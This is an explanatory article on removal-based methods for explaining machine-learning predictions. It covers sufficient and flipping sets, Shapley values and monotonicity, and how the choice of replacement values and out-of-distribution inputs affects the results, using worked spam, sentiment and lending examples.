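# Explaining a model's prediction by removing inputs: what is enough to keep it and what must go to change it

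## Two questions about a prediction: what was enough, and what did it depend on?

Removal-based explanation is a family of methods for finding out why a machine-learning model gave a particular output for a particular input. The model is a function that takes an input, such as an email, an image or a row of a table, and returns numbers, such as a probability for each class. Training adjusts the model's internal parameters until its outputs fit a large set of examples. A big neural network has so many parameters that nobody can tell from reading them why one email went to the spam folder. Removal-based methods instead take away part of the input, run the unchanged model again and compare the outputs.

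Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, counted 26 published methods that explain models by removing inputs. Three choices define each method: how it removes parts of the input, which output it examines, and how it combines the results into an explanation. Many of these methods explain one prediction at a time. Du, Liu and Hu (2018), in *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*, call such an explanation local, as opposed to a global explanation of how the model works overall. A local explanation may not generalise, so a correct explanation of why one email was classified as spam may be useless for the next email.

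A tester can run the experiment in two ways. One is to remove the parts that seem to matter least for as long as the prediction holds, and whatever remains was enough for it. The other is to remove the parts that seem to matter most until the prediction changes, and the prediction depended on what was removed. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, named the two versions for images. Their "preservation game" looks for the smallest region that must stay to keep the class score, and their "deletion game" looks for the smallest region whose removal makes the score drop sharply. The two games can end at different regions, for reasons that can be seen even in models with two or three words of input.

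### Definitions

A unit is the piece of input that the tester removes at one time, such as a word, a sentence, a pixel, an image region or a table column. Few models accept an input with a missing piece, so the tester usually replaces the unit with another value, such as a zero, an average colour or a mask token. The choice of replacement can change the result. The score is the number the tester tracks, usually the model's probability for the class it first predicted.

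Let D be the set of all units in the input and S any subset of D. Let v(S) be the score when the units in S keep their original values and all other units are given replacement values. Then v(D) is the original score and v(∅) is the score with everything removed. The prediction stays the same as long as the score is at least some threshold t, which is 0.5 for two classes.

| Term | In words | Notation |
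|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out importance of unit i | The fall in the score when unit i alone leaves the full input | v(D) − v(D∖{i}) |
| Sufficient set S | Keeping S and removing everything else preserves the prediction | v(S) ≥ t |
| Flipping set R | Removing R from the full input changes the prediction | v(D∖R) < t |

Every run of the model tests both definitions. Suppose the tester keeps S and removes the rest, R. If the prediction stays the same, S is sufficient, and if it changes, R is a flipping set. So a table of the model's scores for every subset is enough to answer both questions.

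The two answers can still look very different, because only small sets are informative. The full input is trivially sufficient, and removing everything normally flips the prediction, so a useful set should contain nothing superfluous. A set is subset-minimal if no proper subset of it passes the same test, and smallest if no other passing set has fewer units. A smallest set is always subset-minimal, but a subset-minimal set may be much larger than the smallest.

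Many papers call a flipping set "necessary", which can mislead readers. In the logical sense, which Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) define in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, x is necessary for y if y never occurs without x. A flipping set need not be necessary in this sense. Removing the word "prize" may flip the verdict on one email even if the model classifies thousands of other emails without that word as spam.

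### Three models small enough to check by hand

Suppose two spam filters score an email whose only informative words are "free" and "prize". The either-word filter gives a spam probability of 0.9 if at least one of the words is present and 0.1 otherwise. The both-words filter gives 0.9 only if both are present.

| Words kept | Words removed | Either-word filter | Both-words filter |
|---|---|---|---|
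| free, prize | none | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| free | prize | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| prize | free | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| none | free, prize | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the either-word filter, {free} is sufficient and so is {prize}. The only flipping set is {free, prize}. Removing either word alone leaves the score at 0.9, so each word has a leave-one-out importance of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, even though nothing else in the email contributes to the prediction.

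The answers swap in the both-words filter. The pair of words is the only sufficient set, and each word alone is a flipping set with a leave-one-out importance of 0.8.

The two filters have matching scores for the full email and for the blank one, and in both filters removing the two words lowers the score by 0.8. Leave-one-out importances can't be read as shares of that 0.8, since they add up to 0 in one filter and 1.6 in the other.

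Something like the both-words pattern appears in real image classifiers. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the deletion game generally gave sparser explanations than the preservation game, meaning that fewer pixels had to be deleted to destroy the evidence for a class than had to be kept to maintain it. The optimiser that produced the masks was not guaranteed to find the smallest set in either game, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, readers can learn little from the size of a highlighted region unless they know which game produced it.

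In both filters, the two answers at least involve the same words. They do not in a third model, a sentiment classifier that reads the review "good, not bad". It gives a 0.9 probability that the review is positive when the words present are "good" alone, "not" and "bad" together, or all three, and 0.1 for every other combination.

| Words kept | Words removed | Score | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
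| good, not, bad | none | 0.9 | the original prediction: positive |
| good, not | bad | 0.1 | {bad} is a flipping set |
| good, bad | not | 0.1 | {not} is a flipping set |
| not, bad | good | 0.9 | {not, bad} is sufficient |
| good | not, bad | 0.9 | {good} is sufficient |
| not | good, bad | 0.1 | {good, bad} is a flipping set |
| bad | good, not | 0.1 | {good, not} is a flipping set |
| none | good, not, bad | 0.1 | all three words are a flipping set |

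The smallest sufficient set is {good}. The subset-minimal flipping sets are {not} and {bad}, and neither overlaps it. One analyst could therefore correctly report that "good" was enough for the positive rating, while another correctly reported that the rating depended on "not". The leave-one-out importance of "good" is zero, because "not bad" keeps the prediction the same without it, while "not" and "bad" each get 0.8.

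Removing either "not" or "bad" alone flips the prediction, but removing both brings the positive rating back, as in the row that keeps only "good". A tester who removes words one by one and stops at the first change would miss this.

The best-known candidate for a better importance number for each word is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, but it doesn't solve this problem. A unit's Shapley value is the amount it raises the score when it is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the units one at a time. In the either-word filter, the word added first raises the score by 0.8 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.4. In the both-words filter, the word added last raises the score by 0.8, so each again averages 0.4. In the sentiment classifier, all three words get the same value, 0.8/3 or about 0.27. The Shapley values are therefore identical for the two filters,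 and they don't show the special position of "good" in the classifier.

Watson and colleagues argue for reporting sets on related grounds. They show that a Shapley value measures how much a unit adds, on average, to the sufficiency of a random subset, and they prefer to name the particular subsets whose sufficiency passes a threshold. However, the list of subsets can be long. A model that needs any five of ten words has 252 subset-minimal sufficient sets, which are harder to read than ten Shapley values.

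### Monotonic models

The sentiment classifier behaves oddly only because restoring a word can undo its prediction. With only "good" present, the output is positive, but restoring "not" makes it negative. A model is monotonic for a given input if this never happens, meaning that whenever a set S is sufficient, every set containing S is sufficient too. Both spam filters are monotonic.

In a monotonic model, every sufficient set shares at least one unit with every flipping set. Suppose a sufficient set S and a flipping set R shared no unit. Then removing R would leave all of S in place, so D∖R would contain S. By monotonicity, D∖R would also be sufficient, so removing R would not change the prediction. This contradicts the assumption that R flips it.

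*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) proves a version of this for graded outputs. A set is sufficient if keeping it leaves the output within a tolerance ε of the original. It is necessary if removing it brings the output within ε of a baseline, the model's average output over reference inputs. This can be harder than flipping the prediction. The two sets must overlap if ε is less than half the distance between the original output and the baseline, and at least one of the sets keeps its property no matter which units are added to it.

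The sentiment classifier fails that last condition for both kept and removed sets. Adding "not" to the kept set {good} makes it insufficient, and adding "bad" to the removed set {not} restores the original score. The answers to the two questions can therefore have no words in common without contradicting each other.

Other papers define "monotonic" differently, so a reader applying a theorem from one paper to another has to check which definition is meant. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) adopts a definition that orders the values of each feature and the classes, and requires that raising feature values never lowers the class. This implies the property defined here as long as every replacement value is at or below the original value. If keeping S yields the original class, restoring more units cannot lower the class or raise it above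 the class of the full input, so the class stays the same.

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, mean something else: the best set of n units always lies inside the best set of n + 1. Under that assumption, one ranking of the units gives the best subset at every size. The sentiment classifier violates it, since the best single word is "good" and the best pair is "not" and "bad". No ranking of the three words can give both of these sets, so a heat map, which shows a ranking in colour, cannot give both either.

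Neither this nesting property nor monotonicity implies the other. If the only sufficient sets among three units are {a}, {a, b} and {a, b, c}, the best sets nest, but the model is not monotonic because restoring c to {a} changes the prediction. Now suppose only {b, c} and the full input are sufficient, and a alone scores slightly higher than b or c alone. This model is monotonic, but its best sets do not nest because the best single unit, a, is not in the best pair, {b, c}.

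Real models' scores are not always monotonic. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, covering a box-shaped region over a truck's back bumper raised the classifier's probability for "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850, giving that region a leave-one-out importance of −0.133. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) shows an image for which keeping a well-chosen 15% or so gave a higher score than keeping the whole picture. In both cases, restoring the rest of the image lowers the score. This is a weaker departure from monotonicity than the sentiment classifier's, because a score can drop without the prediction changing. Two images can't show how often real predictions flip back and forth, but they do show that monotonicity can't be assumed.

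### Causes of an output and causes in the world

A removal test is an experiment in which the tester sets part of the model's input to a chosen value, holds the rest fixed and observes the output. The underlying reasoning is to imagine that an event had not happened and consider whether the outcome would have been different. Covert and colleagues point out that psychologists call this a subtractive counterfactual. Philosophers know it as the method of difference, one of five methods for finding causes that John Stuart Mill set out in *A System of Logic*.

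Mill compares two situations that are alike except that only the first contains a circumstance A. If an effect occurs only in the first, then A was its cause or "an indispensable portion of its cause", at least in that instance. Mill adds that this holds even if something quite different produces the same effect elsewhere.

This method works unusually well on models because a tester can make two inputs that differ in only one unit, and a deterministic model always gives the same output for the same input. Two patients or two harvests, by contrast, always differ in more than one way.

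We can measure a unit's effect starting from the full input or from a blank one. Leave-one-out importance compares the full input with the input minus one unit. We can also compare a blank input with one that contains only that unit. In the either-word filter, removing "free" from an email that also contains "prize" doesn't change the prediction, but adding "free" to a blank email does. Both results are correct, but each holds only for the background against which "free" was tested.

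Judea Pearl's probabilities of causation, which Watson and colleagues review, have the same two starting points. The probability that x was a necessary cause starts from a case in which x and the outcome both occurred, and measures how likely it is that the outcome would not have occurred without x. The probability that x is a sufficient cause starts from a case in which neither occurred, and measures how likely it is that the outcome would have occurred with x. For one input and a deterministic model, each probability is either 0 or 1.

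Lawyers use a plainer form of the test, the "but-for" test, which Halpern (2015) states in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* as "but for A, B would not have occurred." *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) describes it as perhaps the most widely used test of actual causation in tort cases. A flipping set supports the same kind of claim, for example that this model would not have rated this review positive but for these words.

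The claim is only about the model. Covert and colleagues insist on separating the causes of a model's behavior from the causes of the outcome it predicts, because most models learn from observational data, from which causes in the world are hard to establish.

A but-for claim about a model can be true even when the matching claim about the world is false. Du and colleagues recount a well-known example in which a rule-based model of mortality among pneumonia patients contained a rule that having asthma lowered the risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated patients with asthma more aggressively and those patients did better as a result. If a tester deletes the asthma entry from a patient's record and the predicted risk goes up, the but-for claim about the model is true. But it would be a serious mistake for a doctor to conclude that asthma protects people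 from pneumonia, or for a hospital to use the prediction to decide who could do with less care.

It is as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that a factor the test doesn't identify had no effect on the patients. The treatment helped the patients in this example, but if the record has no column for treatment, no removal test on that record can identify it. A factor can also be in the record and matter a great deal to the patient, yet have an importance of zero because the model learned to ignore it. This is not a defect in the method for someone auditing the model, who would want to discover a dependence on asthma, but it means the test gives someone studying pneumonia at most a hint about where to look.

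### Why redundancy defeats single removals

Philosophers and lawyers have long known that the but-for test can miss a cause when something else would have produced the same effect. In a standard example that Halpern gives, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy had not thrown, so the test absurdly implies that her throw was not a cause.

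*Causes and Explanations* (2013) describes two versions of a forest fire involving two lit matches. In one, either match alone would have burned the forest down, and in the other, both were needed. These versions correspond to the two spam filters. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) uses the same two cases with lightning and an arsonist. When either is enough, neither passes the but-for test alone and the only cause is the two together, whereas when both are needed, each passes by itself. Formal theories of actual causation repair the test by holding other facts fixed or changing them first.

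In removal tests, redundancy means that two or more units are each enough to keep the prediction, so removing any one of them changes nothing. A single removal is therefore more informative when it flips the prediction, because the prediction must have depended on the removed unit. If the prediction stays the same, the unit may be irrelevant, or another unit may also be enough. Mill's confidence in the method of difference applies only when the effect disappears.

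Removing words from the input also cannot show how a filter reached its score. One either-word filter might check for "free", find it and return 0.9 without ever looking for "prize". Another might look for both words and return 0.9 if it finds either. Their tables of scores are identical, but in the first filter "free" plays Suzy's part and "prize" plays Billy's, while in the second the words play equal parts. Halpern separates Suzy from Billy by adding variables for whose rock actually hit the bottle. The counterpart for a model would be to look at its internal steps.

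Redundancy matters because removing one unit at a time is a common way to score importance. Six of the 26 methods that Covert and colleagues catalogue do this, and only one tests each unit by including it alone. Their experiments suggest that how much redundancy distorts the scores depends on the data. One model used 12 census features to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. For one person, single removals gave an explanation that disagreed with several other ways of summarising the scores, and the researchers suspected that the remaining features already saturated the output. Averaged over 256 people, though, single removals were about as close to Shapley values as single inclusions were.

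The problem was clearer on images of handwritten digits. With a second model trained to imitate the original when pixels are missing, removing individual pixels had a negligible effect, and the resulting importance map was mostly noise. This is expected when a pixel's neighbours carry nearly the same information.

*SeqMaestro* (2026), which describes a system for drawing biological hypotheses from nucleotide sequences, accounts for the asymmetry in its rules. The system refits a ten-feature model without one feature and measures how much the error on held-out data rises. If another feature in the model correlates strongly with the missing one, the error barely rises, however closely the missing feature is associated with the outcome. The rules therefore count the test as conclusive only when the error measurably rises. When several of the model's features belong to one correlated cluster,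 the system also tests the effect of removing the whole cluster.

However, refitting tests for redundancy in the data, because a refitted model can learn to rely on a substitute input that the original model ignored. The redundancy in the either-word filter is in one fixed function, and a tester can find it only by running that function without both words.

Removing units in groups solves this problem when the tester knows which units belong together. Otherwise, the number of groups to test grows quickly with the length of the input. A sentence of twenty words has 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 1,048,576 subsets in all, and each needs its own run of the model. Practical procedures therefore remove units in a particular order and test only a small fraction of the subsets. If the model is not monotonic, the sets they find can depend on that order.

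## Choosing what to remove and what to put in its place

The scores for the subsets of an input depend on decisions the tester makes before the first run. Three of these decisions make up the framework of Covert and colleagues: how to remove inputs, which output to measure and how to summarize the results. No choice restricts the others, and Covert and colleagues built and compared more than 60 new methods by recombining the choices behind 26 existing ones. The framework takes the units of input as given, so the tester has to choose those first.

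### The unit, the output and the summary

Removing small units can give a more detailed explanation, but neighbouring pixels or words are often redundant. Larger units reduce this problem but give a coarser explanation, because a whole sentence gets a single score even if only one word in it is decisive. Researchers who study language models often accept this loss of detail because prompts are long. For example, *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) tests explanations by replacing whole sentences of the prompt with end-of-sequence tokens, which normally mark the end of a text.

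An odd result may be due to the size of the units removed. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compares pairs of language models on yes/no questions about a passage, to see whether the same sentences matter to both. Median agreement about the sentences was 0.451, and in every pair the models agreed less about the sentences than about the answers. Because whole sentences might have been too coarse a unit, the researchers repeated the test by deleting single words. They ran 10,000 of the 476,154 possible deletions per model.

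A tester can also exempt some units from removal. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) used four datasets that pair a document with a question or claim, and removed words only from the document. Any set of words found sufficient in such a test is sufficient only together with the question or claim.

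The results can also depend on which output is measured. The label is enough to identify sufficient and flipping sets, but the probability also shows changes too small to flip the label. Some methods convert the probability p to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Log-odds rise whenever the probability does, so both scales rank single removals from one input in the same order, but the sizes of the changes differ. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99 is only 0.009 in probability but about 3.3 in base-2 log-odds, while a fall from 0.6 to 0.5 is 0.1 in probability and about 0.6 in log-odds. Averages over many inputs can therefore rank units differently on the two scales.

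Other methods measure the change in the loss, the penalty that the output would receive in training given the correct answer. Here, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Suppose a filter gives a legitimate email a spam probability of 0.9, and removing "free" lowers it to 0.4. The word contributed 0.5 to the spam probability. Removing it also lowers the loss from 2.30 to 0.51, so "free" made the filter less accurate on this email. A tester needs the change in probability to explain the verdict and the change in loss to improve the filter.

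Another option is to measure the loss against the model's original output instead of the correct answer. This detects changes that tracking only one class's probability can miss. For example, if three classes start at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and a removal swaps the last two probabilities, the leading class stays at 0.6 even though the output has changed.

The most common summary in the catalogue is the Shapley value. LIME, another widely used method, switches off many random combinations of units and fits a simple additive model to the resulting scores. Methods that report a set use either the preservation game or the deletion game, and the Masking Model method uses both at once. Covert and colleagues prefer Shapley values as the most complete summary. They warn that set-based methods depend on settings the user picks and may select only one unit from a correlated group.

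### How the replacement alone can change the answer

Suppose a lender's model computes a score of 0.4 + 0.01 × age − 0.1 × missed payments and approves a loan when the score is at least 0.5. An applicant is 40 years old and has missed no payments, so the score is 0.8. The average applicant in the lender's data is 42 and has missed four payments.

| Replacement value | Score without age | Score without payment record |
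|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Original value plus noise between 0 and 1 (mean score) | 0.805 | 0.75 |

When removed values are replaced with zeros, age is both a flipping set and a sufficient set. The clean payment record has an importance of exactly 0 because its real value is already 0. With averages, the payment record is both a flipping set and a sufficient set, and age has a slightly negative importance. With noise, removing either column alone does not flip the decision.

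All three rows are correct. Replacing inputs with zeros compares the applicant with a newborn who has missed no payments, while replacing them with averages compares the applicant with a typical customer. Most people who ask why the loan was approved would want the second comparison, but nothing in the model requires it.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved a general version of this for linear models. Replacing an input with zero changes the output by the input's weight times its value. Adding noise changes the output by the weight times the noise, regardless of the input's value. The best explanation therefore ranks inputs by weight times value when they are replaced with zeros, and by weight alone when uniform noise is added. Picard and colleagues also compared more than 15 explanation methods on an image classifier, using over 2,000 images. They deleted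 the pixels each method ranked highest, and the best-performing method depended heavily on what replaced those pixels.

### Fixed replacements

**Deleting** a token adds nothing foreign to the text. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) measured how deletion affects the accuracy of classifiers built on BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words. Deleting one word lowered accuracy by 3.5 points on film reviews, 4.9 on pairs of sentences and 1.1 on long reading passages. Deleting about half the words, as LIME does, lowered it by 16 to 26 points, though some of that loss is to be expected when half the text is missing. Deletion also shifts the position of every later token and often breaks the grammar. It can't be used for tables, or for image models that need a complete grid of pixels.

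**Zero** is easy to compute, repeatable and available for any numerical input. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, trace its popularity to the idea that inputs near zero are neutral for a simple model. That reasoning fails when the model adds constant terms or when the tester masks only part of the input. Zero can also be informative, as with the applicant's zero missed payments, or a normal value, as with black pixels in a brain scan.

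An **average** avoids extreme values. Covert and colleagues show that it gives the right expected output if the units are independent and the model is linear, which is rarely true of models that need explaining. An average may also be a value that never occurs, such as 0.5 in a column that can only hold 0 or 1. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adds that using a mean or any other fixed value does not necessarily remove information from an image, since a model may respond to the pattern of the mask. It recommends blurring or inpainting, which fills the gap with plausible content.

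**Blurring** part of an image leaves no hard-edged hole, but Covert and colleagues point out that large objects such as mountains remain visible. The blurred patch still depends on the pixels it is supposed to replace, so they don't count blurring as full removal.

**Noise** added to the original value can have the same problem, because part of that value remains. *Noiser* (2025), a method for language models, deliberately keeps the noise within bounds and uses ten noise vectors to make the results more consistent. A small disturbance measures how sensitive the output is near the original input, not what the model would do without the word.

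A **mask token** is the symbol that replaces hidden words while a model like BERT learns to fill gaps, so the model has seen it before. But *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) notes that this training usually hides only 12% or 15% of the tokens, whereas a removal test may hide all of them. Fine-tuning, the further training that fits a model to one task, can also erase what the model learned about the token. Chat models usually have no mask token, so testers have to use another symbol or delete the text.

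Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, pass information between tokens through a mechanism called attention. Setting the **attention mask** to zero for a removed token blocks information from flowing from it to the other tokens, while its position in the text stays reserved. Hase and colleagues introduced this way of removing tokens for explanations. It requires access to the model's internal settings, which companies that sell use of a model over the internet often don't provide.

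### Sampling from other inputs

A tester can also replace the removed units with values from other inputs, run the model with many such replacements and average the scores. Marginal sampling draws the values from the whole dataset, regardless of the remaining units. Conditional sampling draws only values that occur together with the remaining units.

The both-words filter shows how much this matters. It gives 0.9 if "free" and "prize" are both present and 0.1 otherwise. Suppose "prize" occurs in 10% of all emails but in 80% of those that contain "free", and the tester removes "prize" from an email that contains both words.

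| Way of removing "prize" | Calculation | Score | Importance of "prize" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | word absent | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Marginal sampling | 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Conditional sampling | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.16 |

The first two flip the verdict and the third does not, so "prize" is a flipping set only if the tester ignores the words around it.

Covert and colleagues nevertheless argue for conditional sampling. A classifier's output estimates the probability of spam given the whole email, so the score after a removal should estimate the probability given only what is left. The laws of probability require the probability of spam given "free" to be an average of the probabilities with and without "prize", weighted by how often "prize" accompanies "free". They prove that, for any given distribution of the data, averaging over the conditional distribution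 is the only rule that meets this requirement. A fixed default value meets it only in an imaginary dataset where every input holds the default, and marginal sampling meets it for the real data only if the units are independent. Conditional sampling makes the scores consistent with one another and with the data, but they can still be wrong if the model's estimates are bad.

The argument against conditional sampling is that it changes the question the explanation answers. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) describes the choice as being true to the model or true to the data. When units are correlated, marginal sampling creates unrealistic combinations, so the model has to extrapolate. Conditional sampling keeps the combinations realistic but brings in relationships that the model may not use.

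Suppose a lender's records list both annual and monthly salary, and the model uses only the annual figure. Under conditional sampling, removing the annual salary doesn't change the prediction, because the monthly figure determines it. The monthly salary alone can even be a sufficient set, although the model never uses it. Marginal sampling gives the monthly salary an importance of zero, which correctly describes the model.

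Covert and colleagues acknowledge that unused features can appear important under their preferred rule, and they suggest other kinds of removal for users who want to know how the model calculates its output. This property can still help an auditor use conditional sampling to find out whether a model's decisions correlate with a sensitive attribute that it doesn't use directly.

In practice, nobody has the true conditional distribution. A tester could look for other records that match the remaining units, but few will match if there are many columns or continuous values. The usual substitutes are a generative model that fills the gaps, a separate predictor for each subset, or one predictor trained to handle missing inputs. For language models, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) avoids placeholders by comparing the probability of the response given the full prompt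 with its probability once the information from one token is dropped.

### Why infilling hides predictable words

Pham and colleagues examined input marginalization, a method that uses BERT to predict words for a gap and averages the classifier's output over those words, weighted by their likelihood. When "hot" is hidden in the sentence "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff," BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so the original sentence gets nearly all the weight in the average. The other words share a weight of 0.0003, and since the classifier's probability can't change by more than 1, the average can't differ from the original score by more than 0.0003. The method therefore assigns "hot" almost no importance, however much the classifier relies on it.

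Pham and colleagues confirmed this by randomly resetting the weights of the classifier's last layer three times. The scores for "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero, although a score that describes the classifier should change when the classifier does. The problem extends beyond a few set phrases. Across three datasets, BERT guessed the hidden word correctly 49% to 65% of the time, with an average confidence above 0.8 in those correct guesses.

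Conditional sampling gives "hot" zero importance because the word adds no information to that sentence. A defender of the method could call that the right answer, but it describes the sentence, and the tester wanted to know about the classifier. Annual salary had the same problem in the lending example, where it got no importance because it could be inferred from another column.

Infilling can hide a dependence in images as well. Picard and colleagues consider a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If a tester removes the snow, an inpainting model will restore it to match the rest of the winter scene. If the tester removes the dog, the model will fill the space with more snow. The image contains snow either way, so a tester looking for this kind of flaw would probably miss it.

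Infilling works better when many words are removed at once. When Pham and colleagues used BERT to fill in the words that LIME removed, the explanations improved slightly but consistently on measures that involve retraining the classifier after removal. The explanations didn't agree better with the words that people had marked as important. For single words, they found no evidence that infilling was better than plain deletion.

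### Inputs the model has never seen

A photograph with black squares in it is usually out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the inputs the model was trained on. Blacking out parts of an image can skew the prediction, an effect Jain and colleagues call missingness bias. They studied it in ResNet-50, an image classifier that slides small filters over the picture and so can't simply skip the blacked-out parts. When they blacked out parts of a picture of a flatworm, ResNet-50 classified it as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which parts they chose. When they blacked out a random half of each image in a large set, the predictions shifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton.

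The bias affects explanations. When Jain and colleagues removed the least relevant regions first, ResNet-50 still changed its prediction quickly, so a tester would wrongly conclude that the prediction depended on those regions. When they produced LIME explanations with eight different fill colours, explanations of the same prediction made with two different colours agreed hardly more than random explanations would.

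A vision transformer can avoid the holes because it cuts the image into patches and treats each patch as a token that carries its own position. A tester can then drop some patches and leave the rest where they were. Jain and colleagues tested a transformer this way, and it kept its original predictions even when large parts of the image were gone. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives further examples in which transformers classify such images correctly and ResNet-50 does not. Its claim that dropping tokens causes no missingness bias is stronger than a handful of examples can support, especially since a model trained on complete images has never seen one with most of its patches missing.

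A transformer also loses this protection if the tester blacks out the pixels instead. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a vision transformer that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. Blacking out irrelevant regions changed the prediction to "healthy", even though the tumour was still visible. A naive reader of this test would conclude that the diagnosis depended on healthy tissue.

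No fixed replacement avoids the problem entirely. Picard and colleagues tested eleven on images, measuring how much class evidence each one removed and how far it moved the image from the nearest training example in the model's internal representation. The replacements that removed more evidence also moved the image further. The model also made confident predictions for many images made up entirely of the replacement. Picard and colleagues then computed, for each model, an image that gives its final layer almost no information. This gave a better compromise, but the image looked very different from one model to the next, so one model's blank image may not work for another.

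#### The argument from random seeds

The usual objection to such inputs is that a tester can't tell whether the score fell because information disappeared or because the input looked strange. Hase and colleagues credit this objection to Hooker and colleagues, but don't think it works against a test of a single trained model. The cause of the drop is clear in that case, because the tester replaced some features and the prediction changed. Training on such inputs might have changed the model's response, but it would also have produced a different model.

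Hase and colleagues' own objection concerns how people interpret explanations. People told that a word was important will assume that the model learned from data to treat the word as evidence. But training data does little to determine how a model responds to inputs unlike any it has seen. Those responses depend largely on the model's prior (the tendencies built in by its design and training settings) and on the random seed, a number that fixes its starting weights and the order of its training examples. Hase and colleagues call an explanation based on such responses socially misaligned, a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, because it conveys something other than what people expect.

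Their example is a BERT model that learns to rate the sentiment of single words. To measure a word's importance, the tester replaces it with the mask token, so the model receives only a mask token, an input that never appeared in the sentiment data. Suppose the model rates "good" at 0.9. If it happens to rate the mask token at 0.5, the importance of "good" is the difference, 0.4. If a model trained with another random seed rates the mask token at 0.9, the importance of "good" is zero, although both models learned the same thing about the word.

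A fixed model's response to a removal is still a fact about that model. An engineer who needs to know how a deployed classifier behaves when dirt covers part of the lens should run this kind of test. But the brain scan example shows only that the verdict changed when black squares covered the region, not that the model used the region as evidence. A tester who can't change the model can at least repeat the test with several replacements and see which results hold. Neither flipping set in the lending example would pass that check.

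#### Which replacements disturb a model least

Hase and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa, a close relative, on two text datasets with ten random seeds each. They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens in five ways and measured the resulting accuracy. Because each comparison removed the same tokens, the researchers attributed differences in accuracy to how unfamiliar the replacement was to the model.

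Attention masks and mask tokens did best. On film reviews, zero vectors were up to 10.5 points less accurate than mask tokens with BERT, and deletion was up to 4.7 points less accurate than attention masks with RoBERTa. Averaging over words proposed by a language model was regularly more than 10 points behind the best method, so a classifier may not respond normally even to text that looks natural to a person. Accuracy is an indirect measure of this, because part of the loss from deleting tokens may come from erasing any trace of where the gaps were.

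The distortion grows with the amount of text removed, so these results don't necessarily conflict with those of Pham and colleagues, who questioned the need for realistic replacements after finding that deleting one word hardly lowers accuracy. The smallest removal in the other experiment was a fifth of the text.

The choice of replacement affects the two tests unequally, because a tester looking for a flipping set may remove only a few units, while one checking a small sufficient set has to replace almost everything. Picard and colleagues found this imbalance in two common scores for image explanations. One starts from a blank image and restores the most important pixels, and about 80% of its value comes from images far from the training data. The other starts from the full image and removes pixels, and most of its value comes from images much closer to the training data.

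*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found a similar gap when it replaced components inside a transformer instead of parts of the input. When the researchers replaced the components they had identified as important with zeros, averages or values from other inputs, the results agreed to within seven points. When they kept only those components and replaced the others, 33% of predictions survived with zeros, 5% with averages and 3% with values from other inputs. A claim that some part was enough to keep a prediction therefore means little unless it includes what replaced the rest.

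### Training models on incomplete inputs

Hase and colleagues train the model on incomplete inputs so that it becomes familiar with them. In their method, Counterfactual Training, each batch contains every example twice with the same label, once in full and once with only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens left. Accuracy on complete inputs fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, while accuracy on incomplete inputs rose by up to 22.9 points. The choice of replacement then made little difference. The largest remaining gap they report was 2.2 points, between attention masks and zero vectors with 80% of the tokens removed. They don't claim that the training removes all influence of the random seed. The training also changed explanations' scores in their search experiment, often for the worse.

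A similar approach works for images. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with a random half of the patches missing, its predictions became much more stable when patches were removed. The same retraining made little difference to the vision transformer, because dropping its tokens had already had little effect on its predictions.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar extended the idea to any amount of masking. During fine-tuning, they left half of each batch intact and masked the other half at rates drawn evenly from 0% to 100%. The words that an explanation picks out may still form a pattern that random masking rarely produces, so they also checked whether the training had worked. Their statistical test compares the model's internal activity on inputs masked according to an explanation with its activity on randomly masked examples. Failing the test suggests that an input is unfamiliar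 to the model, though passing doesn't prove that it is familiar. When they applied the method to 16 datasets, explanations that themselves work by masking became consistently more faithful.

The company Guide Labs does this training from the start, throughout pretraining. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe the company's Steerling-8B, a language model that learns by reconstructing masked text. They argue that a removal test is valid only if training prepared the model for that kind of removal. Steerling-8B came within roughly 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The company also built other interpretability features into the model, so this comparison doesn't show how much masking alone lowers performance.

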